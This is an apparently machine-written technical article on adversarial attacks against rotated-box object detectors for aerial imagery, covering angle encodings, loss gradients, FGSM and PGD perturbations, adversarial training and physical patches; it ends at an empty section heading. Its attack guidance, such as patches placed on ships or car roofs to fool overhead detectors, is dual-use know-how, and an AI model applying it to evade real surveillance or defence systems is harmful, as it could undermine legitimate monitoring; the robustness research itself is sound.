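# Adversarial attacks on and robust training of rotated-box detectors for aerial imagery

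## Rotated-box detectors and adversarial examples

A rotated-box detector is a neural network that finds objects in an image and gives each one a class, a confidence score and a rectangle that can lie at any angle. It is mainly used on aerial imagery, where ships, planes and vehicles point in every direction. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Researchers worked out much of the theory of adversarial examples on image classifiers, which output a single label per picture. A rotated-box detector outputs a list of boxes, each with its own angle, so it has more outputs to attack and defend.

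### Why overhead images need rotated boxes

Most objects in ground-level photographs are upright, so a horizontal box, whose sides run parallel to the image edges, fits them well enough. In aerial images, objects can point in any direction, and a horizontal box can fit them poorly. In an invented example, ships 100 pixels long and 20 wide are moored side by side at 45 degrees to the image edges, with 5 pixels of water between neighbours. The smallest horizontal box around one ship is a square about 85 pixels on each side, and the ship fills only 28% of it. The rest is water and parts of other ships. The horizontal boxes around two neighbouring ships share 46% of the total area they cover, while rotated boxes around the same ships do not touch. *DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017) describes such crowding as extreme but common, and states that the best detectors of the day could not tell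 such objects apart.

A rotated box is defined by its centre coordinates, width, height and angle, $(x, y, w, h, \theta)$. Papers define the angle differently. Han, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Align Deep Features for Oriented Object Detection*, always treat the long side as the width and let the angle run from −45 to 135 degrees. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor-free Oriented Proposal Generator for Object Detection*, need only −45 to 45 degrees because they let either side be the width. Rotating a rectangle by 180 degrees leaves it unchanged, so no convention needs a wider range than that, and none distinguishes a ship's bow from its stern. Whatever the range, two nearly identical boxes can have angles at opposite ends of it, which causes a jump in the training loss called the boundary discontinuity.

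To compare two boxes $A$ and $B$, researchers use rotated IoU (intersection over union), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|-|A\cap B|}$$

IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Two rectangles at different angles intersect in a convex polygon with at most eight corners, so the area of their intersection is easy to compute exactly. In a real example from a car park, given by Cheng and colleagues, their baseline detector matched one vehicle to a horizontal candidate box that contained at least four. That box had an IoU of 0.16 with the vehicle's true rotated box, while a rotated candidate reached 0.87.

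### Removing duplicates and keeping score

Most detectors produce several boxes for the same object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the extras. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for rotated boxes. Rotated NMS first drops every box with confidence below one threshold. Then, wherever two remaining boxes have a rotated IoU above a second threshold, it drops the one with the lower confidence.

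*Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) sets the overlap threshold for non-maximum suppression (NMS) to 0.3 for horizontal boxes and 0.1 for rotated ones. In the invented row of ships, neighbouring horizontal boxes have an IoU of 0.46, so NMS deletes one ship of every neighbouring pair even if the network detected every ship. The rotated boxes have an IoU of 0, so NMS keeps them all.

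The confidence threshold also affects measured accuracy. When Ding, Zhou and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 on RTMDet-s, a small detector, accuracy on the DOTA dataset fell from 76.86% to 75.61%. The number of objects an attack is counted as hiding therefore depends partly on the threshold the experimenter chose.

Those percentages are mean average precision, or mAP. For each class, the evaluator sorts all detections by confidence and goes down the list. It marks a detection as correct if its IoU with a true box of that class reaches a fixed threshold and no earlier detection has been matched to that box. At each point on the list, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over classes. The score is called mAP50 (many papers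 write AP50) at a threshold of 0.5 and mAP75 at 0.75. The stricter mAP75 is more informative about angles, since the predicted box around a long ship can be several degrees off and still pass at 0.5.

### The datasets

DOTA is the standard benchmark. Xia and colleagues released version 1.0 with 2,806 images and 188,282 labelled objects in 15 classes, including planes, ships, harbours, bridges and two sizes of vehicle. That is about 67 objects per image, against roughly 7 in MS COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. The annotators marked the four corners of each object, so a detector that predicts $(x, y, w, h, \theta)$ needs a rectangle fitted to each label. Half of the images are for training, a sixth for validation and a third for testing. The organisers do not release the test labels, so researchers who need the true boxes to compute an attack have to use the training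 or validation images.

Later versions are harder. Version 1.5 uses the same images but adds labels for objects under 10 pixels, which brings the number of labeled objects to 402,089. Version 2.0 has 11,268 images and almost 1.8 million objects. Scores on different versions are not comparable.

The other large benchmark is DIOR-R, which Cheng and colleagues made by labeling the existing DIOR dataset with rotated boxes. It has 23,463 images, about 192,500 objects and 20 classes. The original DIOR labels are horizontal, so results on DIOR, unlike those on DIOR-R, can't show how well a detector predicts angles.

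*Oriented RepPoints for Aerial Object Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes two smaller datasets that are often used. HRSC2016 has 1,061 images of ships, taken around well-known harbours. UCAS-AOD has 1,510 images with 14,596 cars and aeroplanes.

### One image through a two-stage detector

Aerial images are often too large for a graphics card's memory. Ding, Xue and colleagues cut them into squares of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels that overlap by 200 pixels, run the detector on each square, and merge the results with a final round of non-maximum suppression (NMS). A 4,000 × 4,000 pixel image makes 25 squares.

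*Oriented R-CNN for Object Detection* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced Oriented R-CNN, a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes regions that may hold an object, and the second classifies each region and corrects its box. Given one such square showing the harbour, a convolutional network produces feature maps at five resolutions, with fine grids for small objects and coarse ones for large objects. At each grid position, the first stage places three horizontal starting boxes, called anchors, of different shapes. With the usual grid spacings of 4 to 64 pixels, the square gets about 262,000 anchors.

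For each anchor the network outputs a score for whether an object is there, plus six numbers. Four of the six shift and stretch the anchor into the upright rectangle that would just enclose the rotated object. The other two, $\Delta\alpha$ and $\Delta\beta$, place the object's corners on the sides of that rectangle. If the enclosing rectangle has centre $(x, y)$, width $w$ and height $h$, the four corners are

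$$(x+\Delta\alpha,\; y-\tfrac{h}{2}),\quad (x+\tfrac{w}{2},\; y+\Delta\beta),\quad (x-\Delta\alpha,\; y+\tfrac{h}{2}),\quad (x-\tfrac{w}{2},\; y-\Delta\beta).$$

These corners usually form a parallelogram, so the detector lengthens the shorter diagonal to match the longer one. This gives a rectangle, and the direction of its long side is the first angle the detector computes. The detector keeps up to 2,000 proposals from each feature map, thins them with a quick horizontal NMS at a threshold of 0.8, and passes the best 1,000 to the second stage.

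The second stage lays a 7 × 7 grid over each proposal, tilted to the proposal's angle, and averages the features inside each cell. Xie and colleagues call this step rotated RoIAlign. It is meant to produce similar features for a ship at 45 degrees and a ship at 0 degrees. Fully connected layers then produce a probability for each class, including "background", and a final correction to the box. The detector keeps boxes with a class probability above 0.05 and runs rotated NMS at a threshold of 0.1. Xie and colleagues measured an mAP of 75.87% on DOTA at about 15 images a second.

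### Single-stage and transformer detectors

A single-stage detector has no separate step that crops out regions. S²A-Net, by Han and colleagues, starts with one square anchor per grid position, which a small subnetwork turns directly into a rotated box with an explicit angle. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution samples nine points on an upright grid, but S²A-Net moves these points to spread them over the rotated anchor. It predicts the final class and box from the features sampled there, and still applies non-maximum suppression (NMS) afterward.

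In both designs, an early box controls where later layers sample features. If a perturbation rotates that box, the features used to compute the class score change too. This is an inference from the architecture rather than a measured effect, but it is a reason not to treat the angle as an isolated final output.

Transformer detectors do not use NMS. In AO2-DETR (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the network generates rotated proposals across the feature maps and feeds the highest-scoring ones into a decoder as "object queries". The decoder turns each query into either one box with a class or "no object". The network is trained to avoid duplicates. Other detector families may assign many candidates to one true object during training, but AO2-DETR pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing with the lowest total matching cost, and is trained to output "no object"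 for all the other predictions.

Early transformer detectors were less accurate than other detectors. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared many designs with the same ResNet-50 feature extractor on DOTA version 1.0 in *Explore Intrinsic Geometry for Query-based Tiny and Oriented Object Detector*. Oriented R-CNN had an mAP50 of 75.69%, S²A-Net 75.29%, and AO2-DETR, an early transformer, 70.91%. Their own transformer reached 76.63%, or 78.00% with a stronger feature extractor, and 69.27% on DIOR-R. On DOTA version 1.5 it reached only 68.88% with ResNet-50, which shows how much the tiny objects lower accuracy. The best of the real-time transformers that Ding, Zhou and colleagues built scores 80.15% on version 1.0. These are all clean accuracies, measured on images that nobody has tampered with.

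### How to compute an adversarial perturbation

Training a network means adjusting its weights to make a loss small. An attacker holds the weights still and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Write $I$ for the image, $T$ for its true boxes and classes, $\phi$ for the weights and $L$ for the loss. (Most papers use $x$, $y$ and $\theta$ here, which would clash with the box.) The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, one small number per pixel and colour channel, that solves

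$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\phi,\, I+\delta,\, T).$$

The condition under the "max" prevents any value in the image from changing by more than the budget $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a pixel value of 120 on the usual 0 to 255 scale can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes can be enough. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$, then moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the unfavourable direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the shift grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to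 happen to them.

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows from this. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and takes one full-size step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_I L(\phi, I, T)\big).$$

The attacker then clips the result to the range of valid pixel values, as described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). FGSM uses a single gradient for the whole perturbation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as fast rather than optimal.

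Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient before each one:

$$I^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(I^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_I L(\phi, I^{t}, T)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. PGD is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative loss. It could get stuck at a poor local maximum. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone, but their evidence came from classifiers of small images.

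For a classifier, $L$ measures only whether the label is right, but a detector's loss is a sum of terms. In the first stage of Oriented R-CNN, for example, one term measures errors in predicting whether an object is present, and another measures errors in the six numbers that describe the box. An attacker can raise the whole sum or a single term, such as the angle term, which is the part of the box loss that depends on the predicted angle.

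### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbed images computed against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\phi,\, I+\delta,\, T)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the worst version of each image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on those versions. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed images. With ten PGD steps, this takes about eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one in normal training.

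If the loss in the formula stays small for every perturbation within the budget, no attack within that budget can succeed. Real networks fall short of this guarantee. The best models of Mądry and colleagues kept about 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The guarantee also applies only to the loss and budget used in the formula.

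### White-box and transfer attacks, perturbations and patches

The gradient formulas are for white-box attacks, in which the attacker can compute gradients on the target model. An attacker without that access can use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on a different model and applies it to the target. Transfer attacks work because models with different designs and training data tend to fail on the same examples. They are usually weaker than white-box attacks. For example, the CIFAR10 model that kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks kept more than 64% against transfer attacks.

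If images computed on another model fool a detector or classifier more often than images computed on the model itself, something is wrong, because an attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier against FGSM, which cut its error on FGSM images computed on the classifier itself from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error was higher, at 19.6%, on images computed on the original, undefended model, so the single gradient step had missed more damaging perturbations within the same budget. Comparing the two error rates takes little compute and is a useful check on any claim of robustness, for detectors as much as for classifiers.

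FGSM and PGD both produce a perturbation that changes every pixel in the image slightly. To use one, an attacker needs access to the digital file somewhere between the camera and the detector. An adversarial patch leaves most of the image unchanged and alters one area visibly, with no limit on how far the pixel values move. The optimisation is much the same, with a fixed region in place of the budget $\varepsilon$. An attacker can print the patch and place it on a ship's deck or a car's roof without access to the file, but it has to work from whatever height and angle, and in whatever light, the camera captures it.

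## How the angle enters the training loss

When an attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, the part that runs through one object's predicted angle $\theta_p$ is a product:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_p}\,\nabla_I\, \theta_p .$$

The vector $\nabla_I \theta_p$ describes how much each pixel changes the predicted angle, and it depends on the network. The derivative $\partial L/\partial\theta_p$ comes from the loss formula alone. Its sign determines which way an attack turns the box, and its size determines how much weight the angle has relative to the rest of the loss.

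FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the loss gradient at each pixel. If an attacker maximizes only one object's angle term, multiplying that term by a thousand doesn't change the attack. With several terms or objects, the attacker sums their gradients before taking the sign, so their relative sizes affect the result.

### Smooth L1 on the angle difference

The oldest approach treats the angle as a fifth number to regress. As Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) set out in *Learning High-Precision Bounding Box for Rotated Object Detection via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, the network predicts offsets from an anchor box with subscript $a$:

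$$t_x=\frac{x-x_a}{w_a},\quad t_y=\frac{y-y_a}{h_a},\quad t_w=\ln\frac{w}{w_a},\quad t_h=\ln\frac{h}{h_a},\quad t_\theta=\theta-\theta_a .$$

The regression loss compares each predicted offset with the true one and sums the results. A common choice for the comparison is smooth L1, which Zhu, Wu and Du (2019), in *Adaptive Period Embedding for Representing Oriented Objects in Aerial Images*, write as

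$$S(z)=\begin{cases}0.5\,z^2 & |z|<1\\ |z|-0.5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The predicted and true angles are both measured relative to the anchor's angle, which cancels in their difference. The angle term is therefore the smooth L1 loss $S(\Delta)$, where $\Delta=\theta_p-\theta_t$ is the predicted angle minus the true angle, in radians. Its derivative is $\Delta$ when $|\Delta|$ is at most one radian (57 degrees) and $\pm1$, with the same sign as $\Delta$, when the error is larger.

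$S(\Delta)$ does not depend on the object's shape. A 5-degree error gives a loss of 0.004 for both a square storage tank and a ship five times as long as it is wide, although the overlap with the true box falls to 0.92 for the tank and 0.80 for the ship.

### The boundary discontinuity

Suppose the permitted range is −90 to 90 degrees, a ship lies at 89 degrees, and the detector predicts −89. The two boxes differ by only 2 degrees, because turning a rectangle by 180 degrees leaves it unchanged. But the loss is calculated from the raw difference of 178 degrees, which gives 2.61. A 2-degree error anywhere else in the range gives a loss of 0.0006, about 4,000 times smaller.

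Yang, Yan and He (2020), in *On the Arbitrary-Oriented Object Detection*, attribute the problem to the limited range of the angle, because the ideal prediction lies just outside that range. During training, gradient descent therefore rotates the box the long way round, through all the wrong orientations in between.

For an attacker the same formula works backwards. The derivative at −89 degrees is −1, so raising the loss lowers the angle:

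| Predicted angle | Raw difference | Smooth L1 loss | Real angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −89° | 178° | 2.61 | 2° |
| −90° | 179° | 2.62 | 1° |
| −91° | 180° | 2.64 | 0° |
| −93° | 182° | 2.68 | 2° |
| −181° | 270° | 4.21 | 90° |

At −91 degrees, the predicted box matches the true box even though the attack has increased the loss. A strong attack moves the angle past this point but wastes some of its perturbation budget, while a weak attack leaves the detector more accurate than it was before.

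If objects point in all directions equally often and every prediction is off by 2 degrees, only about one box in 90 falls across the boundary. But its loss has a derivative of 1, compared with 0.035 for an ordinary 2-degree error, so it supplies about a quarter of the total angle derivative. In an attack that sums the loss over a whole image, that box influences the gradient at shared pixels far more than its neighbours do. These effects are derived from the formula, not measured. An attacker can avoid the problem by maximizing a periodic function such as $\sin^2\Delta$, whatever loss the detector was trained on. Adversarial training that reuses the raw training loss has the same problem.

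### Whether code libraries wrap the difference

MMRotate, a library for rotated-box detectors from the open-source group OpenMMLab, wraps angles when it encodes and decodes boxes, but not in its default loss calculation. The wrapping function (*Source code for mmrotate.core.bbox.transforms*) adds 90 degrees, takes the remainder after division by 180, and subtracts 90, so −91 degrees becomes 89. The box encoder (*Source code for mmrotate.core.bbox.coder.delta_xywha_rbbox_coder*) applies this function to the true angle minus the anchor's angle, and again to the final predicted angle. The default loss (*Source code for mmrotate.models.dense_heads.rotated_anchor_head*) uses the predicted offset minus the target offset, without wrapping the difference.

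Whether the jump remains therefore depends on the anchor. With a horizontal anchor at 0 degrees, the ship's target offset is 89 and the predicted offset is −89, so they still differ by 178. With a rotated proposal at −88 degrees, the true angle minus the proposal's angle is 177, which wraps to −3. The offset for a prediction of −89 is −1, so the difference is 2. The jump now occurs for objects at right angles to their anchors. This will seldom happen in a second stage that starts from good rotated proposals, but it happens for every upright ship in a single-stage detector with horizontal anchors.

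An optional setting called edge swap lets the encoder exchange width and height when that gives a smaller rotation from the anchor. This keeps targets within 45 degrees of the anchor and moves the jump in the target angle to 45 degrees.

The library does not wrap angles in one of its conventions, which follows the OpenCV image library, restricts angles to between 0 and 90 degrees, and lets either side be the width. The example settings for Rotated RetinaNet, a single-stage detector, in OpenMMLab's *Tutorial 1* use this convention with edge swap off and a plain L1 loss, $|\Delta|$. For example, a ship's predicted box might be 100 wide and 20 high at 1 degree, and its true box 20 wide and 100 high at 89 degrees. The boxes are nearly the same, with orientations 2 degrees apart, but the angle adds 1.54 to the loss and each side adds $\ln 5=1.61$, for a total of 4.75. An attacker who raises this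 loss turns the box towards the correct orientation, so the harm comes from making the box longer and thinner.

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), which describes a family of real-time detectors, takes a different approach. It subtracts the nearest multiple of 180 degrees from the predicted angle minus the true one, so no jump remains. It also removes a step from earlier versions, which squeezed the network's raw output $z$ into a fixed range with the S-shaped sigmoid function $\sigma$:

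$$\theta_p=(\sigma(z)-0.25)\,\pi .$$

The sigmoid confines the angle to between −45 and 135 degrees and is almost flat near both ends. At −44 degrees it passes back about one forty-fifth as much gradient as at 45 degrees. An attacker could not turn a box past either end of the range, and might mistake the small gradient there for robustness. Without the sigmoid, YOLO26 should not present this obstacle to a white-box attack, though this is again an inference.

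### Angles as classes

Yang, Yan and He replace regression with classification. They divide the range of angles into bins, one degree wide by default, and the network outputs a score for each. Rounding to the middle of a bin introduces an error of at most half a degree, and a quarter of a degree on average. For a box with an aspect ratio of 9, they calculate that an error of a quarter of a degree lowers the IoU by only 0.02.

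An ordinary class label would count a miss by one bin as badly as a miss by 90. Their circular smooth label gives partial credit to neighbouring bins, and the first and last bins count as neighbours. If $d_k$ is the distance around the circle from bin $k$ to the true bin, the target for bin $k$ is

$$y_k=g(d_k),$$

where $g$ is a bump that falls from 1 at the centre to 0, such as a Gaussian curve. The bins for 89 and −89 degrees are two steps apart, so the boundary discontinuity disappears.

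Write $z_k$ for the network's raw score for bin $k$ and $p_k=\sigma(z_k)$ for the probability. With cross-entropy loss on each bin, the gradient that reaches the image is

$$\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_I z_k .$$

Yang, Yan and He use the focal loss, which gives less weight to bins the network already gets right, but the pattern is similar. There is no single derivative with respect to the angle, and nothing in the sum favours a clockwise or an anticlockwise turn. If an attacker suppresses the scores around the true angle, the box takes the angle of whichever bin then scores highest. That may be a neighbour only a few degrees away, since the network was trained to score neighbours highly. Raising the score of a bin 90 degrees from the true angle turns the box more directly.

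One-degree bins over 180 degrees need 180 outputs per anchor, so Yang, Yan and He also offer a shorter encoding, the Gray coded label. It gives each bin a binary code that differs from those of its neighbours in one digit, and eight outputs cover 256 bins. However, two codes that differ in one digit do not always belong to neighbouring bins. In an eight-digit Gray code, 00000000 is bin 0 and 01000000 is bin 127, which over a 180-degree range is a turn of 89 degrees. An attacker who flips that one output would turn the box almost perpendicular to the ship. To cause the same turn with the circular smooth label, the attacker would have to lower one group of scores and raise another.

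### Periodic encodings

Another way to close the circle is to predict the sine and cosine of a multiple of the angle. A rectangle repeats every 180 degrees, so Zhu and colleagues use $\mathbf v=(\cos2\theta,\sin2\theta)$. For angles of 89 and −89 degrees the two vectors are 0.07 apart. If the predicted vector has length 1, half the squared distance to the true vector is

$$\tfrac12\|\mathbf v_p-\mathbf v_t\|^2=2\sin^2\Delta,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_p}=2\sin2\Delta .$$

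Smooth L1 gives the same value as long as neither component is off by more than 1. The derivative always points away from the true box, is largest at an error of 45 degrees, and falls to zero at 90, the largest possible error. An attacker can therefore follow the derivative to increase the error towards that maximum.

In practice the network outputs two unconstrained numbers, so the vector they form can have any length. The detector reads the angle from the vector's direction and ignores its length, but the loss depends on both. If the prediction points the right way but is slightly too long, raising the loss makes it longer, and the box does not turn. If it is slightly too short, the attack shrinks it to zero and then reverses it, so the angle stays correct until it jumps by 90 degrees. In both cases, an attacker who measures progress by the loss would misjudge the effect on the angle.

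A square looks the same after a 90-degree rotation, so Zhu and colleagues add a second vector, $(\cos4\theta,\sin4\theta)$, which also repeats every 90 degrees. They multiply the first vector by $\min\big((w-h)/(0.5h),\,1\big)$, so it has full length at aspect ratios of 1.5 and above and shrinks to zero as the box becomes square. The second vector always keeps its full length, so this encoding passes back an angle gradient even for square objects.

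Zhao and Li (2023), in *ABFL*, leave the network's output as a plain angle and put the periodicity in the loss:

$$L=1-\frac{e^{\kappa\cos2\Delta}}{2\pi I_0(\kappa)\,\gamma}.$$

Here $I_0$ is a Bessel function and $\gamma$ a scaling constant, which together keep the loss between roughly 0 and 1. $\kappa$ sets how sharply the loss rises with the angle error, and Zhao and Li tested values from 2 to 50. The derivative is proportional to $\sin2\Delta\;e^{\kappa\cos2\Delta}$. At $\kappa=10$ it peaks at an error of 9 degrees, and at 45 degrees it is about 4,000 times smaller. An attack on the summed loss would turn the box a little and then largely stop changing its angle, because the other terms would outweigh the angle term.

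Recent detectors still use periodic encodings. *ABBSPO* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) predicts the angle with a phase-shifting coder, which outputs several cosines of the doubled angle at equally spaced phase shifts. With three outputs, these are $\cos(2\theta)$, $\cos(2\theta+120°)$ and $\cos(2\theta+240°)$. The detector outputs rotated boxes but trains on horizontal ones, so it has no true angle to regress. It learns orientation partly by comparing its predictions on an image with those on rotated and flipped copies. Lee and colleagues note that this comparison gives a loss of zero if the predictions turn with the image, even when they are all wrong. They therefore add a term that compares the pixels on either side of the object's supposed axis of symmetry. An attacker who raises the comparison loss makes the predictions inconsistent across copies, but does not necessarily make the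 box on the original image wrong.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *RiO-DETRv2*, combine bins with a periodic encoding. Their detector is a transformer that corrects each box over several layers. In its first layer, the network spreads probability $P(n)$ over candidate turns $\psi(n)$ that cover the full 180 degrees, and takes their circular average:

$$\Delta\theta=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{atan2}\Big(\sum_n P(n)\sin2\psi(n),\ \sum_n P(n)\cos2\psi(n)\Big).$$

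Each later layer covers a narrower range of turns, and the training target is always the shortest turn from the current angle to the true one. For the ship at 89 degrees and the prediction at −89 degrees, the target is a turn of −2 degrees.

Gradients here reach the image through every candidate rotation. During training, however, Hu and colleagues multiply each object's angle loss by a quality score that falls as the predicted box becomes less accurate overall, and they pass no gradient through the score. If an attacker tried to increase this training loss, the angle term would lose weight as the attack began to work. Removing the score from the attack loss would prevent this.

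### Corner offsets

A network can also describe a rotation without an angle, by placing the box's corners on the sides of an upright outer rectangle. The first stage of Oriented R-CNN does this. Ding, Zhou and colleagues use the same idea to refine boxes in one of their real-time transformers, but predict a probability distribution for each number. Write $W$ and $H$ for the width and height of the outer rectangle, $\epsilon$ for the distance from the top corner of the rotated box to the top right of the rectangle, and $\eta$ for the distance from the rightmost corner to the bottom right. For a box $w$ by $h$ turned anticlockwise by less than 90 degrees,

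$$\epsilon=h\sin\theta,\qquad \eta=w\sin\theta,\qquad \tan\theta=\frac{\eta}{W-\epsilon}.$$

With the outer rectangle and $\epsilon$ fixed, $\partial\theta/\partial\eta=\cos\theta/w$. When the long side is nearly horizontal, a one-pixel change in $\eta$ turns it by 0.6 degrees for a ship 100 pixels long and by nearly 6 degrees for a vehicle 10 pixels long.

Rotating the box without distorting it also requires coordinated changes to $W$, $H$ and $\epsilon$. An attacker who changes only $\eta$ shears the box into a parallelogram, which the detector then converts into a rectangle of a different size.

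This encoding also has a jump. A 100 by 20 ship turned 1 degree anticlockwise from horizontal has offsets of 0.35 and 1.75 pixels. Turned 1 degree clockwise, it has offsets of 99.98 and 20.00 pixels, because a different corner is now the highest. The jump occurs for both horizontal and vertical ships, whereas before it occurred only for vertical ones.

Detectors that regress all four corners directly have a similar problem. Yang, Yan and He show that rotating a box slightly can change which corner comes first in the list, and the loss then compares each predicted corner with a neighbour of the correct one.

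Gliding Vertex is an earlier encoding in the same family. It predicts the outer rectangle and four ratios that measure how far each corner has slid along its side. It also predicts the share of the outer rectangle that the rotated box fills. When this share is close to 1, the detector outputs the outer rectangle, which avoids the jump for nearly upright boxes. But an attacker can exploit this rule by pushing the predicted share close to 1. For a 100 by 20 ship lying at 45 degrees, the detector then returns a horizontal box with an IoU of only 0.28, even if every corner ratio is still correct.

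### Point sets

Oriented RepPoints, the detector of Li, Chen and colleagues, predicts a small set of points spread over the object and converts them into a box. One conversion takes the smallest rectangle that encloses the points. One side of that rectangle always runs along the line between two of the outermost points, $\mathbf p_i$ and $\mathbf p_j$, so the angle and its sensitivity are

$$\theta=\mathrm{atan2}(\mathbf p_j-\mathbf p_i)\ \ (\text{up to }90°),\qquad \left\|\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\mathbf p_j}\right\|=\frac{1}{\|\mathbf p_j-\mathbf p_i\|}.$$

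Moving one of the two points that set the box's angle by a pixel turns the box by 0.6 degrees if the points are 100 pixels apart and by 2.9 degrees if they are 20 apart. Points inside the outline receive no gradient from the box. When two candidate rectangles have nearly the same area, a tiny movement can make the detector switch between them, so the angle jumps. The gradient does not indicate that this jump is near.

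### Boxes as Gaussians

The remaining family gives up comparing numbers one by one and compares whole boxes. It turns each box into a two-dimensional Gaussian, an elliptical cloud with the box's centre as its mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ given by

$$\Sigma^{1/2}=R\begin{pmatrix}w/2&0\\0&h/2\end{pmatrix}R^{\top},$$

where $R$ is the rotation by $\theta$. Angles of 89 and −91 degrees give the same matrix, so there is no boundary and no dispute over which side is the width.

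The Wasserstein loss measures how far probability has to move to turn one Gaussian into the other. Yang, Yang and colleagues give the general formula. For two boxes with the same centre and size, it reduces to

$$D_W^2=\tfrac12\Big[(w^2+h^2)-\sqrt{(w^2+h^2)^2-(w^2-h^2)^2\sin^2\Delta}\,\Big],$$

$$\frac{\partial D_W^2}{\partial\theta_p}=\frac{(w^2-h^2)^2\sin2\Delta}{4\sqrt{(w^2+h^2)^2-(w^2-h^2)^2\sin^2\Delta}} .$$

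The raw distance is measured in square pixels. For small errors, its derivative is about $2{,}215\sin2\Delta$ for a ship 100 pixels long and 20 wide, and about $22\sin2\Delta$ for one 10 pixels long and 2 wide. An attack on the raw distance, summed over an image, would therefore act mainly on the largest elongated objects.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Yang, Yang and colleagues propose instead, does not depend on scale. In the direction from prediction to truth it is

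$$D_{KL}=\tfrac12(\boldsymbol\mu_p-\boldsymbol\mu_t)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}(\boldsymbol\mu_p-\boldsymbol\mu_t)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_t^{-1}\Sigma_p)+\tfrac12\ln\frac{|\Sigma_t|}{|\Sigma_p|}-1 .$$

With equal centres the first term is zero, and with equal sizes so is the logarithm. The trace becomes

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_t^{-1}\Sigma_p)=\Big(\frac{w^2}{h^2}+\frac{h^2}{w^2}\Big)\sin^2\Delta+2\cos^2\Delta .$$

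Halving this, subtracting 1 and replacing $\cos^2\Delta$ with $1-\sin^2\Delta$ leaves

$$D_{KL}=\tfrac12\Big(\frac{w^2}{h^2}+\frac{h^2}{w^2}-2\Big)\sin^2\Delta,\qquad \frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial\theta_p}=\tfrac12\Big(\frac{w^2}{h^2}+\frac{h^2}{w^2}-2\Big)\sin2\Delta .$$

Yang, Yang and colleagues write this derivative without the factor of ½ and state that it is at least $\sin2\Delta$, with equality for a square. But substituting $w=h$ makes the derivative 0.

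| Aspect ratio | KL coefficient | KL derivative at 5° error | Smooth L1 derivative at 5° error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 11.52 | 2.00 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 39.51 | 6.86 | 0.09 |

KL divergence compares Gaussians fitted to the predicted and true boxes, so the effect of an angle error depends on the box's shape. Rotating a square box doesn't change the loss because its Gaussian is circular. A ship's box gives a narrow ellipse, and a small rotation moves the ends of the ellipse sideways, which KL divergence measures relative to the small width of the true box. For small angle errors, the derivative of KL divergence with respect to angle is larger than that of smooth L1 once the aspect ratio exceeds 1.62.

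When an attacker raises the KL loss on an image of a harbour with ships and square storage tanks, the angle gradient comes entirely from the ships, and the tanks contribute gradients only for position and size. This weakens the attack only slightly, because a square rotated by 45 degrees, the worst case, still has an IoU of 0.71 with the original.

The derivative with respect to the angle also depends on the box's length. If the attack stretches the predicted box for a ship from 100 to 120 pixels, this derivative grows by 46%, so a box that is already too long is easier to rotate.

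Training code usually limits the loss for very bad boxes with a function such as $1-1/(1+\ln(1+D_{KL}))$. For a ship with an aspect ratio of 5, the derivative of the limited loss with respect to the angle peaks at an error of about 8 degrees and is nine times smaller at 45 degrees. An attacker using the KL loss to rotate a predicted box therefore gets a strong gradient at the start of the rotation and a much weaker one later.

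### Near-square boxes

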